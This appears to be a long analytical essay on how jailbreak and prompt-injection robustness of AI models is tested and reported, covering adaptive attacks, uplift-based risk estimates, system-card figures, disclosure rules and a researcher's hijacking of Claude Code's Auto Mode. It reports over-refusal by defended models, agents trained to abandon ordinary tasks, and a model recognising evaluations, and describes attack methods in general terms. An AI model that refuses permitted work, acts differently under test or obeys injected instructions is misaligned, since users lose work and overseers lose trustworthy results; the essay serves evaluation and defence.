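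Others have raised the same objection about other systems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning and objects that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who else would want to. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who knew of no concrete evidence that a real intruder had ever used gradients, the calculations inside a model that show which changes to an input would help an attack.

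But attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes and keep the best ones, which resembles a gradient search with less informed guesses. The paper assumes this without testing it, but an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues makes it more plausible. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had withstood many attempts to fool it with small changes. They fooled it in a median of six tries by drawing a line at a random angle across each image, without access to its internal workings.

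The objection therefore holds against tests that restrict attackers unrealistically or give them access they would never have, but it doesn't justify going back to fixed prompts. A realistic adaptive test of a chatbot would let the attacker start with easy methods, such as copying a public jailbreak or resending a request, and move on to harder ones only if those failed.

A stronger attacker sometimes appears to do worse than a weaker one, as in Cisco's results for Nova 2 Lite. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion" and treat it as evidence that the test was incomplete.

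Someone who can get the same help from a textbook, or from an open-weight model with its refusals removed, gains nothing by jailbreaking a well-defended chatbot. Attack success rates don't account for this, whether or not the attacks are adaptive. To estimate risk, a developer has to work out how much more harm people could do with the system than without it.

### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

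A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes to justify deployments in this way. Clymer and colleagues work through an example for an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. They convert the results of red-teaming into expected harm per year:

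1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each person has completed after each hour of work. An answer scores between 0, for no help, and 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.
2. The developer adds time for safeguards that are hard to test alongside the rest. For example, red-teamers keep their accounts when the system would have banned them, but receive a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.
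3. The developer combines these times with expert estimates of how many people will try to cause harm, how long they will persist, and how their chance of success grows with time. Clymer and colleagues call this an "uplift model".

In simplified form, the model is

expected harm per year = a × D × average of p(t)

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The average is over the times that attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce harm by using up some of that time. If a set of requests supports w days of useful work and takes E days of jailbreaking, then

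p with safeguards, after w + E days = p without safeguards, after w days

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year. Half the attackers give up after 30 days and half after 90, and each day of useful work requires two days of jailbreaking. The success rates below are invented.

| | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, 30-day attackers | 0% | 2% | 0% |
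| Success rate, 90-day attackers | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Successes per year | 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

With safeguards, a 90-day attacker gets only 30 days of useful work, so the chance of success drops from 10% to 2%. A 30-day attacker gets 10 days, which in this example is too few to succeed. The assistant adds 5.5 successes a year without safeguards and 0.5 with them. The developer multiplies the added successes by D to get the added harm, then compares that with a limit set in advance.

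Red-teamers in this example could eventually get every request answered, for an attack success rate of 100%, and the added risk might still be acceptable because the work takes so long. A fixed-prompt test can't estimate E, because nobody spends time looking for a way around the safeguards. This is a strong argument for adaptive testing, but it favours reporting the attacker's effort over a success rate alone.

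Published jailbreaks could quickly make the estimate obsolete. If a jailbreak reduced E to zero, the assistant would again add 5.5 successes a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue after release, and they want the developer to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the risk is forecast to exceed the limit. In one of their simulations, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to use it. They chose the one-month period arbitrarily, and it would be far too long for a harm that someone could cause in a few days. They say their approach is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm.

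Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They acknowledge that some are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative. Among other things, they assume that attempts are independent and that the assistant changes the risk only through its effect on time. They also assume that attackers would make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. But an attacker who knows that one question is heavily guarded might find another way to get the answer.

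The attackers in the example are lone novices with less than $30,000, so its conclusion wouldn't cover an organised group like the ones Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention. The conclusion also holds only if the red-teamers are more capable than those novices on average and the model behaves in the test as it would after release.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The result is proportional to both a and D, so if experts underestimate the number of attempts by a factor of ten, the estimated risk is also ten times too low, however good the red-teaming was. The model may be mainly useful for showing which estimates matter most, since developers have to state them to use it.

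### When every system breaks

If determined attackers can break every system, an attack success rate of 100% for each one doesn't help anyone choose between them. Testers can avoid this ceiling effect by limiting the attacker's resources or by measuring the resources needed to break each system instead, as the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI do.

Fixed-prompt tests have the opposite problem when nearly every attack fails, because they can miss differences between systems that an adaptive test would find. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their method of training AI agents to resist prompt injections with an earlier one, SecOPD, on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. Five kinds of pre-written attack succeeded an average of 0.48% of the time against PIPETTE and 0.52% against SecOPD. An adaptive test, using a search program that could rewrite each injection up to 248 times,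 succeeded on 2 of 40 tasks against PIPETTE and 12 of 40 against SecOPD.

He and colleagues were testing their own method, and their attacker was a small model with 4 billion parameters. A stronger attacker might break both systems on most tasks. But the results show that an adaptive test doesn't have to end with a 100% attack success rate against every system.

A ranking also requires equally strong attacks on each system. *ADVERSA* (2026) used a fine-tuned language model as the attacker, and it sometimes refused to attack. Its refusals used up three of the ten possible attack turns against Gemini. The jailbreak rates were 20% for Gemini, 20% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Claude, but the paper warns that Gemini's rate isn't comparable with the others because Gemini faced fewer attacks.

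The results of adaptive tests are also harder to judge accurately. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, adversarial prompts can distort a model's output until it looks very different from the harmful responses that judges learned to recognise. This is a serious objection to publishing an adaptive rate that only an automated judge has scored. It is less serious for agents in a simulated workplace, where a tester can often check directly whether the agent sent an email or made a payment.

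### Cost and disclosure

Strong attacks are expensive, especially when people carry them out. Even the automated searches by He and colleagues could require hundreds of agent runs per task, plus calls to two other models. A small company can't repeat that for every update.

It doesn't have to, because the value of a strong test depends on the harm at stake. A developer whose model could help someone make a weapon should spend much more on testing than one whose model corrects homework. An inexpensive adaptive test can also be informative, as the 40-task comparison with a small attacker was. A developer that can't afford even that can label its result as a fixed-prompt score, without suggesting that it covers determined attackers.

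Disclosure is a harder problem because casual attackers can copy a working jailbreak published before the developer fixes it, as in the expected-harm example. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that powerful jailbreaks are unsafe to publish openly, but they object to the secrecy agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic require in their bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it gives permission.

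They suggest keeping full prompts and harmful outputs secret, while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them consistently and alert all affected developers. They model it on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988.

The danger comes mostly from the method, so it is a weak reason to withhold the success rate. A statement that experts broke a system in a certain number of hours gives an attacker very little help. But if the method stays secret, outsiders can't easily check the number. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often under unpublished rules, and have an incentive to grade them low. An independent tester with access to the evidence could help with this. (Gleave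 runs FAR.AI, which does such testing for developers, so he has an interest in the proposal, though that doesn't make it wrong.)

### Refusing more to get a better score

A developer under pressure to lower its attack success rate can make the system refuse more often. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that models using either of two defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, refused less than 1% of ordinary reasoning, maths and coding questions on average. On harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, Self-Reminder raised the refusal rate by 8.34 percentage points over the undefended model, and RPO raised it by 16.11. A developer who checked only ordinary questions would miss this increase. Nasr and colleagues also broke RPO, so a defence can inconvenience users without stopping a determined attacker.

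Filters can have a similar drawback. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) compared three and found that Llama Guard, which was better at rejecting attacks, also rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while the other two rejected one and three. Llama Guard rejected 11, or about 1.4%, of the 805 prompts that were not designed to provoke needless refusals. At that rate, it would reject almost 14,000 of every million harmless requests.

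With agents, the side effect may be an unfinished task instead of a refusal. He and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, a standard method, to train Llama-3.1-8B to imitate correct actions on successful attacks. The share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to about 15%. They suggest that such agents may learn to stop whenever they read something that looks like an instruction, which blocks the attack but leaves the user's work undone.

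This objection also applies to fixed-prompt scores, though adaptive testing may make developers more tempted to make their models too cautious, since they can't patch attacks one by one if the attacker keeps inventing new ones. As with Fortress, the remedy is a separate score for needless refusals or, with agents, for completed tasks.

Developers also don't always have to make a model less useful to make it safer. *TERM* (2026) presents a defence that stopped the most attacks and had the fewest needless refusals of the eight compared, on all three models tested. After training with He and colleagues' full method, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 60 before. Both defences were tested by their own developers, but the results are still evidence against assuming that safety requires extra refusals.

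### When everyone uses the same attacker

If adaptive results become the main reported result, evaluators will want a standard attacker to compare systems. Developers will then train against it, and a good result may only mean that a system resists that attacker's usual methods.

Gilmer and colleagues explain that any attack that ignores its target produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so a developer can collect examples and train on them. An attack that responds to the target is harder to prepare for, because changing the target also changes the attack. But even an adaptive program may rely mostly on a few techniques, which a developer can learn to block.

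Experiments that he and his colleagues did with training data suggest how narrow these preferences can be. They ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks and used the successful injections to train two small models. They trained each model either by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. They then tested every trained model on 40 new tasks, with three attacks they had not used in training.

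PISmith broke 68.75% of the practice tasks on Qwen3-4B and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. After reinforcement learning, however, the model trained on PISmith's injections did worse against new attacks. The best of the three succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% against the model trained on RL-Hammer's injections. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the best attack succeeded. The last column is for He and colleagues' own attack program.

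| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but training on its attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. He and colleagues think that both programs kept reusing a few techniques. The programs were rewarded for varying their attacks, but only the wording had to differ, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could earn the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

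PIPETTE tries to reward new techniques instead. One language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, and a statistical method condenses the descriptions into a set of recurring techniques. Another language model then rates how fully the known techniques explain a new injection, on a scale that He and colleagues convert to run from 0 to 1. The attack program receives an extra reward:

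reward for a new technique = 1 − rating if the attack succeeds, and 0 if it fails

Repeating a known trick therefore adds almost nothing. PIPETTE found the most injections on both models (8,299 and 2,112) and produced the strongest defence in all four comparisons, so finding many attacks isn't a disadvantage in itself.

The evidence against PISmith is weaker than "three out of four" suggests. On Llama-3.1-8B, it found only 112 more injections than RL-Hammer, and the resulting defences differed by one or two tasks. On Qwen3-4B, where it found far more, its defence was worse by eight tasks in one comparison and better by one in the other. Even the eight-task gap could be due to chance. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* also notes that the 40 tasks were chosen because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The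 results are good evidence that finding more successful attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but not that it usually leads to a worse one.

He and colleagues also haven't checked their ratings of techniques against human judgement, and they don't claim that a lack of variety fully explains the differences. The attack programs differed in other ways, including how they sampled injections.

A standard attacker is still useful for comparing systems, provided that evaluators also use attackers that the developer has not trained against. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show why the other attackers are needed, since the model resisted new attacks from GPT-Red, which it was trained against, much better than it resisted some other hard attacks.

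The same concern applies to PIPETTE's own results. The PIPETTE paper assumes that a real attacker would know how the defence works, but the two search programs used in its tests had only their standard public instructions, which included nothing specific to PIPETTE. Those programs succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks, with around 250 tries per task. An attacker who had read the paper might do considerably better.

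## What developers, institutes and regulators report now

When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes how it tested the model and what it found. OpenAI tends to report the share of attacks that its models resist, while Anthropic tends to report the share that succeed, often with separate figures for different numbers of attempts. A higher figure is therefore better in OpenAI's reports but worse in Anthropic's.

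The table compares tests from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with tests from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. "Not stated" means the company doesn't give the detail alongside the result.

| Model and test | Result | Attacks | Attempts | Filters | Attacker | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, known jailbreaks | Refused 91.5% to 98.3%, depending on category | Fixed | Average over attacks | Off | Attacker models, including GPT-Red | 95% intervals |
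| GPT-6 Astra, multi-turn jailbreaks | Shown only in a chart | Adaptive | Several budgets | Off | Attackers based on internal red-teaming | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect prompt injection | Resisted 99.79% | GPT-Red's | Average over queries | Not stated | GPT-Red | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan injections | 8.5% ASR | Fixed pool of 1,810 | 15 | On | Gray Swan | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, outside red-teaming | No qualifying jailbreak | Adaptive | Not stated | On | Four private organisations | Not stated |
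| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan injections | 0.2% and 2.0% ASR | Fixed pool of 1,130 | 1 and 15 | Not stated | Gray Swan | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5, coding agent | Broken in 13 of 40 scenarios | Adaptive | 200 | Off | Gray Swan's automated attacker | Can be calculated from the counts |
| Claude Opus 5, browser agent | Broken in 11 of 129 scenarios | Human-written | 10 | Off | Professional red-teamers | Can be calculated from the counts |

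Each row describes a different test, so the table can't show which model is safer. Even the two Gray Swan tests use different pools of attacks.

### OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test

For its fixed test, OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts meant to get past GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. The table shows the share of prompts that each model refused in three of the five categories. The 95% confidence intervals extend at most about five points on either side.

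| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The intervals are too narrow for chance to explain Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't account for how OpenAI chose the prompts. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on 10% of attacks, and the two sets of successful attacks are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the attacks that worked on the first model, the first will refuse none of them and the second will refuse 90%.

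OpenAI acknowledges that it designed the prompts to jailbreak earlier models and that low scores for those models are expected. The effect must be weaker than in the invented example, since GPT-5.6 Sol still refused 59% of the cyber prompts. Astra also did better than its predecessors against adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. It's therefore reasonable to conclude that Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the jump from 5.8% to 97.3% probably exaggerates the difference.

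GPT-6 Luna, the smallest and cheapest model in the family, refused more of the cyber prompts than GPT-6 Sol did. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A customer who chose Luna for its cyber score might get the less useful model for security work.

Some of these conditions can get lost when a company repeats a result elsewhere. *Path to Astra* states in one sentence that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card adds the confidence intervals, explains that the tests ran without filters, and warns about how OpenAI chose the prompts.

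OpenAI's multi-turn test is closer to the adaptive result that the invented developer could report. Attackers read the model's answers and change their strategy, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. OpenAI calls the pass rate the "worst-case defender success rate". It equals 100% minus the ASR at n for these attackers, so a better attacker could produce a lower figure. This is the most informative of OpenAI's jailbreak measures because it shows how resistance falls as attackers get more attempts, but OpenAI gives the values only in a chart.

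### The 99.99% and the 97.13%

In October 2026, OpenAI released new results for the two smaller models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on "instruction hierarchy" and 97.13% on indirect prompt injection, while Luna scored 99.79% and 95.80%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the same figures but takes those for indirect injection from a blog's reading of OpenAI's card. Both articles are secondary accounts, and their agreement is weak confirmation if they draw on the same document.

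The two scores concern different attackers. In the instruction hierarchy test, a user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or an app's developer. OpenAI calls this direct prompt injection, but it is more like a jailbreak because no third party plants the instructions, as happens in the indirect test. An agent that handles email could therefore score 99.99% on the direct test and still be much easier to hijack through a stranger's message.

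The difference of 2.86 percentage points between the scores has little meaning, because the tests use different attacks. Cross nevertheless treats it as a gap that attackers can get through. The failure rate on the indirect test is 2.87%, or about one query in 35.

That rate is an average over queries to the model, so the share of scenarios broken after repeated tries depends on how the failures are spread across scenarios. The table gives the lowest and highest possible shares, assuming that every scenario has equal weight in the average, that tries are independent, and that the chance of breaking a given scenario is the same on every try.

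| Average resistance per query | Scenarios broken after 15 tries | Scenarios broken after 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 97.13% | 2.9% to 35% | 2.9% to 95% |
| 99.79% | 0.2% to 3.1% | 0.2% to 19% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% to 0.15% | 0.01% to 1% |

The low end applies if some scenarios always fail and the rest never do, and the high end applies if every scenario has the same small weakness. An attacker who improves with each try could exceed the high end. A reader who knows only that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks can't tell whether an attacker who keeps trying would succeed in about 3% of scenarios or nearly all of them.

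A score as high as 99.99% shows that the judge rarely marked safe responses as failures. If it had done so for even one safe response in a thousand, the score could not have been above 99.9%. But the score doesn't show how many real failures the judge missed. If the judge missed half of them, the true failure rate would be 0.02%, twice the reported rate but still very low.

Comparisons with older models need similar care. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% on GPT-5.6 Luna. The Sol figure matches the 96.23% resistance in OpenAI's Astra card. If the October test was the same, attacks succeeded about a quarter less often on GPT-6 Sol than on its predecessor, but more often on GPT-6 Luna (4.20%, up from 2.94%). Yet in September, OpenAI said that both new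 models were substantially better than their predecessors at resisting injection. The October versions may differ from the September ones, or OpenAI may have changed the test.

OpenAI has reported different scores for the same model. On refusing dual-use biology requests (which could have harmless or harmful purposes), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.911 in the Astra card and 0.945 in the later October results that Bao describes. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.971, a gain of 0.060 over the older score but 0.026 over the newer one. OpenAI warns that values for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that changes in graders and datasets can make scores from different cards incomparable.

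### Four answers to one question about biology

A reader might want to know how often GPT-6 Astra refuses to help with dangerous biology. OpenAI's card offers at least four figures:

- 97.3% for high-risk requests in the fixed jailbreak test
- 98.2% for severe requests in the same test
- 99.8% for severe requests in a separate test of biology refusals
- 82.9% for requests that SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, thought a model should refuse

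The lowest figure comes from a version with safeguards on, while the two jailbreak figures come from the model without its filters. Adding filters should not make a system easier to misuse, so the difference is probably due to SecureBio using different requests and its own view of what a model should refuse. OpenAI may deliberately allow some of those requests.

SecureBio's test is also useful because it scores responses to harmless requests. Astra refused more of the designated requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did (82.9% compared with 66.2%), but it also allowed fewer of the harmless ones (95.3% compared with 99%), which means it made almost five times as many needless refusals. Astra improved on both counts in OpenAI's own tests, which cover a wider set of topics, so the increase in needless refusals may be specific to biology or to SecureBio's questions.

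### Anthropic's results by number of attempts

Anthropic reports the ASR at one attempt and at fifteen, which shows readers how much an attacker gains from trying again. Comparisons between models therefore depend on which number the reader uses. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. This is true at fifteen attempts, but with only one they were about fifteen times as likely to succeed. If both models had some weakness in every scenario, the ratio would approach one with enough attempts.

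The same passage gives 16.5% at fifteen attempts for Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company. Anthropic ran or commissioned these tests of its competitors on a benchmark it chose, so the results don't show what Meta or OpenAI reports. The benchmark is at least partly independent, since Gray Swan and government institutes helped to build it. But Anthropic could see its own models' results before deciding to feature the benchmark, which is a reason to want an organisation that doesn't sell models to run the same test.

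Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Averaging the two settings would have hidden a serious weakness in computer use.

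For the later Claude Opus 4.8, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, according to a separate VentureBeat article. The coding tasks or the attacker may have changed between the two cards, so the rise from zero may not mean that the model became less robust. Anthropic's safeguards cut the rate by about 70%, to 2.09%, but the benefit could be much smaller against someone who keeps trying. If every scenario had the same chance of failure, fifteen attempts would succeed 67% of the time without safeguards and 27% with them, and after 200 attempts both rates would be above 98%. The real rates would probably be lower because failures tend to be concentrated in some scenarios, but a single-attempt result can't show how much protection remains after repeated attempts.

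Safeguards may also explain why two results for Opus 5 differ. Without added safeguards, red-teamers broke 11 of 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios, most likely with the safeguards on. This is a very good result, but "solved" is too strong. Attackers don't choose at random, and even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero failures in 129 would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

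Anthropic's reports don't form a continuous record either. The Gray Swan test replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had nearly reached the maximum score, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. OpenAI has likewise dropped two prompt injection tests because recent models saturated them. Replacing such tests is sensible, but readers can no longer tell how much of the change in scores since the previous card came from the model. Running both the old and new tests on one or two older models would help them judge this.

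### One model with two scores from Gray Swan

OpenAI also used Gray Swan's attacks on its own models, but Astra's 8.5% at fifteen attempts should not be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is in both companies' reports, had an ASR of 20.0% at fifteen attempts in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The companies used different pools of attacks, and they may have run the model with different settings.

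The only reliable way to compare Astra with Opus 5 is to run both on the same pool. Multiplying Astra's 8.5% by 20/27, which gives 6.3%, would correct for the extra difficulty of OpenAI's pool only if that difficulty affected every model in the same proportion. A pool with many attacks designed for GPT models, for example, might hardly affect Claude.

The comparison between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is better because OpenAI used the same 1,810 attacks for both. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% is large, but OpenAI says Astra had its safeguards on and doesn't say whether Sol did, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the model itself.

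### Red-teaming without the hours

OpenAI also gave four private red-teaming organisations access to Astra with its safeguards on, and told them which stage of the defences had blocked each attempt. Most outside attackers would not get that feedback. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required the attack to get around the company's policies while preserving the model's ability to do the relevant tasks.

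OpenAI doesn't state how many people took part or how long they worked. If the four organisations spent a combined 40 hours, the usual 95% lower limit on the average time to a break would be about 13 hours, compared with about 1,300 hours if they spent 4,000. Readers can't tell which is closer, so the result is much less informative than the UK AI Security Institute's times to a universal jailbreak or Anthropic's record of attacks on its classifiers.

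OpenAI's own red-teamers did find new jailbreaks. They could read the model's private reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, and some of their attacks got the model to help develop software exploits. OpenAI says it added protections against these attacks. It also says that any model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks, and that it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. That aim is reasonable, but a success rate alone can't show whether OpenAI has achieved it.

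OpenAI reports that part of this automated testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours of computation on an Nvidia A100 chip, or almost 23 years on a single chip. The total counts only computation by the model under attack, not by the models that wrote the attacks. OpenAI doesn't say how many separate attacks it ran or how much computation each discovery took, so readers can tell that the search was large but not how hard the model was to break.

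Counts of blocked activity are also weaker evidence than they sound. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 card that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The increase could come from catching more attacks, blocking more innocent users, or both. OpenAI acknowledges the burden on innocent users and lets them retry blocked prompts on less capable models.

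### A newer model can be easier to jailbreak

A result for one model may not apply to its successor, even within the same family. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November 2026, eleven weeks after the Astra card. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the main findings, including a drop in jailbreak resistance in both new models. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse.

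OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the drop. But to tell whether the change fixed the weakness or only made the models refuse more, an evaluator would need to attack them again and measure how often they refuse harmless requests.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. In the earlier card's comparison of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned or implied that it was being evaluated in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original work sessions. These tests involved no attacker, so they don't show that the model resists jailbreaks better when it suspects a test. If it did, an adaptive test would overstate its resistance, however many attempts the attacker had.

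### Duties to test and duties to publish

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to evaluate those models using up-to-date methods. This includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The article doesn't require providers to publish an attack success rate, so a company could meet this duty with a test whose results only regulators see.

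The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains in more detail how a developer can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign still has duties under the Act, but has to show in some other way that it meets them.

Signatories to the safety chapter commit to safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Meeting that standard takes more than replaying a fixed list of prompts. Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that includes their evaluations, but they publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove material from the summary that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

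A developer could keep its jailbreaks secret and still publish the number of attempts, the hours of work and the state of the filters, but the Code largely lets the developer decide whether to do so.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). It is voluntary guidance on running benchmarks and reporting their results, including the statistical uncertainty. Reporting uncertainty would improve many of the figures in system cards. OpenAI, for example, gives intervals for its fixed jailbreak test but not alongside its 99.79% for prompt injection. The guidance is about automated benchmarks, though, so developers would still need another way to decide how long skilled people should spend attacking a system.

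The UK AI Security Institute deals more directly with attackers in its principles for evaluating safeguards. It recommends that developers state whom their safeguards are meant to stop and gather evidence that fits, though the recommendations have no legal force. A developer that follows them would have to explain, for instance, whether fifteen attempts is a realistic limit for the attackers it is worried about.

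## How to state and qualify a safety result

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on its user's computer. It used to ask the user to approve most of them. In Auto Mode, a classifier checks each action instead, and separate filters scan what the agent reads for planted instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that new sessions on most plans would start in Auto Mode. It cited a test that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in Auto Mode. No attack succeeded, and a chart that an Anthropic employee shared gave Opus 5's attack success rate (ASR) as 0.00%.

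Willison responded the next day that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. On 26 August Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as wunderwuzzi, described a targeted attack on Opus 5 in Auto Mode in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). It let him run his own code on the user's machine. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger ran three variants five times each, and that they succeeded three, three and four times, for success rates of 60% to 80%.

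Anthropic told Rehberger that Auto Mode was working as designed. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes his paraphrase of the reply, which called Auto Mode a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic had not addressed the finding publicly when the article appeared. Rehberger thinks the reply and the 0.00% are mixed messages. Crosley considers the reply honest but says Anthropic should never have marketed the 0.00% as a property of the product. Both test results can be correct, and the problem is how to word the first so that the second isn't a surprise.

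### Zero successes in 720 runs

If the runs are independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate p is the value at which the chance of no successes in n runs, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 720 independent runs, it gives a limit of about 0.4%.

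But ten runs of one scenario repeat the same attack on the same task, so they are less informative than ten different scenarios. If all ten runs always had the same outcome, the test would provide only 72 independent observations, and the limit would be about 4%. The correct limit probably lies between this and the limit for 720 independent runs. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the 720 runs are equivalent to roughly 720 / (1 + 9ρ) independent ones. With a ρ of 0.5, that is 131 runs and a limit of about 2.3%.

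No one can estimate ρ from 720 failed attacks, but Trajectory Labs also ran the scenarios on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With Codex's own automatic reviewer on, 42 of 720 attacks (5.83%) succeeded. With ten tries per scenario, those successes could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. If Anthropic had published a count for each scenario, readers would know, at least for that model, how closely repeated runs agreed and how much an attacker gained from ten tries.

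Even 4% is too low a limit on the share of scenarios with a weakness, because ten runs can miss one. An attack with a 10% chance of working on each run has a 35% chance of failing all ten times. If every weakness were of that kind, up to about 6% of scenarios could have one.

Writing the result as "0.00%" makes it look more precise than it is. With 720 runs, the smallest possible rate above zero is 0.14%, so "0 of 720" would be better.

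These limits apply only to attacks drawn the same way as the 72 scenarios. The testers had tuned their attacks on Opus 4.7, an older model, while Rehberger aimed his at Opus 5 in Auto Mode. If his attack worked only 4% of the time, ten successes in fifteen runs would have been practically impossible, so luck doesn't explain the difference. Running the 72 scenarios more times would tighten the limit but wouldn't show how often an attack like his succeeds.

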